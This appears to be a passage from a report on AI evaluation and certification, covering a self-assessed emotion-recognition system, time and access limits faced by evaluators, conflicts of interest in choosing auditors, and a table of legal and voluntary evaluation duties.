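Autischer and colleagues used a questionnaire from the Fraunhofer research organisation to self-assess a program that recognises emotions in faces, which they had rebuilt from an interactive art installation. At first, they couldn't judge fairness because the test data contained too little information about age and ethnicity. Technical testing then exposed gaps in the documentation and uneven performance. They examined two of six areas, and after repairs the program met the criteria in both. They found that the exercise helped them improve the system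 but did not replace the missing standards. They built, repaired and judged the system themselves, which shows how little separation self-assessment requires between these roles.

A 2025 white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria proposes statistical testing within a defined domain. The method used here for the maintenance agent is similar and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to define the domain. This is easier for photographs of machine parts than for bug reports written by strangers.

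### Access, independence and the law

Evaluators are cautious about what they can certify. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to draw meaningful conclusions from results outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more variation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still considers evaluations some of the best evidence available.

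Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Evaluating the maintenance agent would probably take weeks too, mostly for writing realistic scenarios and reading the logs.

Independent evaluation is also hard to arrange in a field of a few dozen organisations. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that it depends on them for access and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power"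 and that only legal mandates would change this.

Few such mandates exist:

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment of high-risk systems | Law, with duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Outside evaluation of large developers' models in the EU | Recommended, according to NPR |
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Law, from 2028 |
| External auditor or evaluator, pledged by six American companies at the White House in September 2026 | Voluntary |
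| The NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | Voluntary, unless a customer's contract requires them |

NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation. The Illinois audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026, will be an exception once they begin. Voluntary rules can also gain legal force indirectly. The National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will use the October practices as a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

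AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who choose their own auditors create a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment being right. Insurers would still have little reason to care about small failures that nobody claims for.

For the maintenance agent, the registry is better placed than the operator to choose the certifier. It could admit only agents certified by a firm it had picked, charge the operator a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and publish the firm's other business with the operator and the model's developer. The registry has its own interests, since it may want the traffic or run agents itself, but it would at least hear the complaints when a certified agent broke something.
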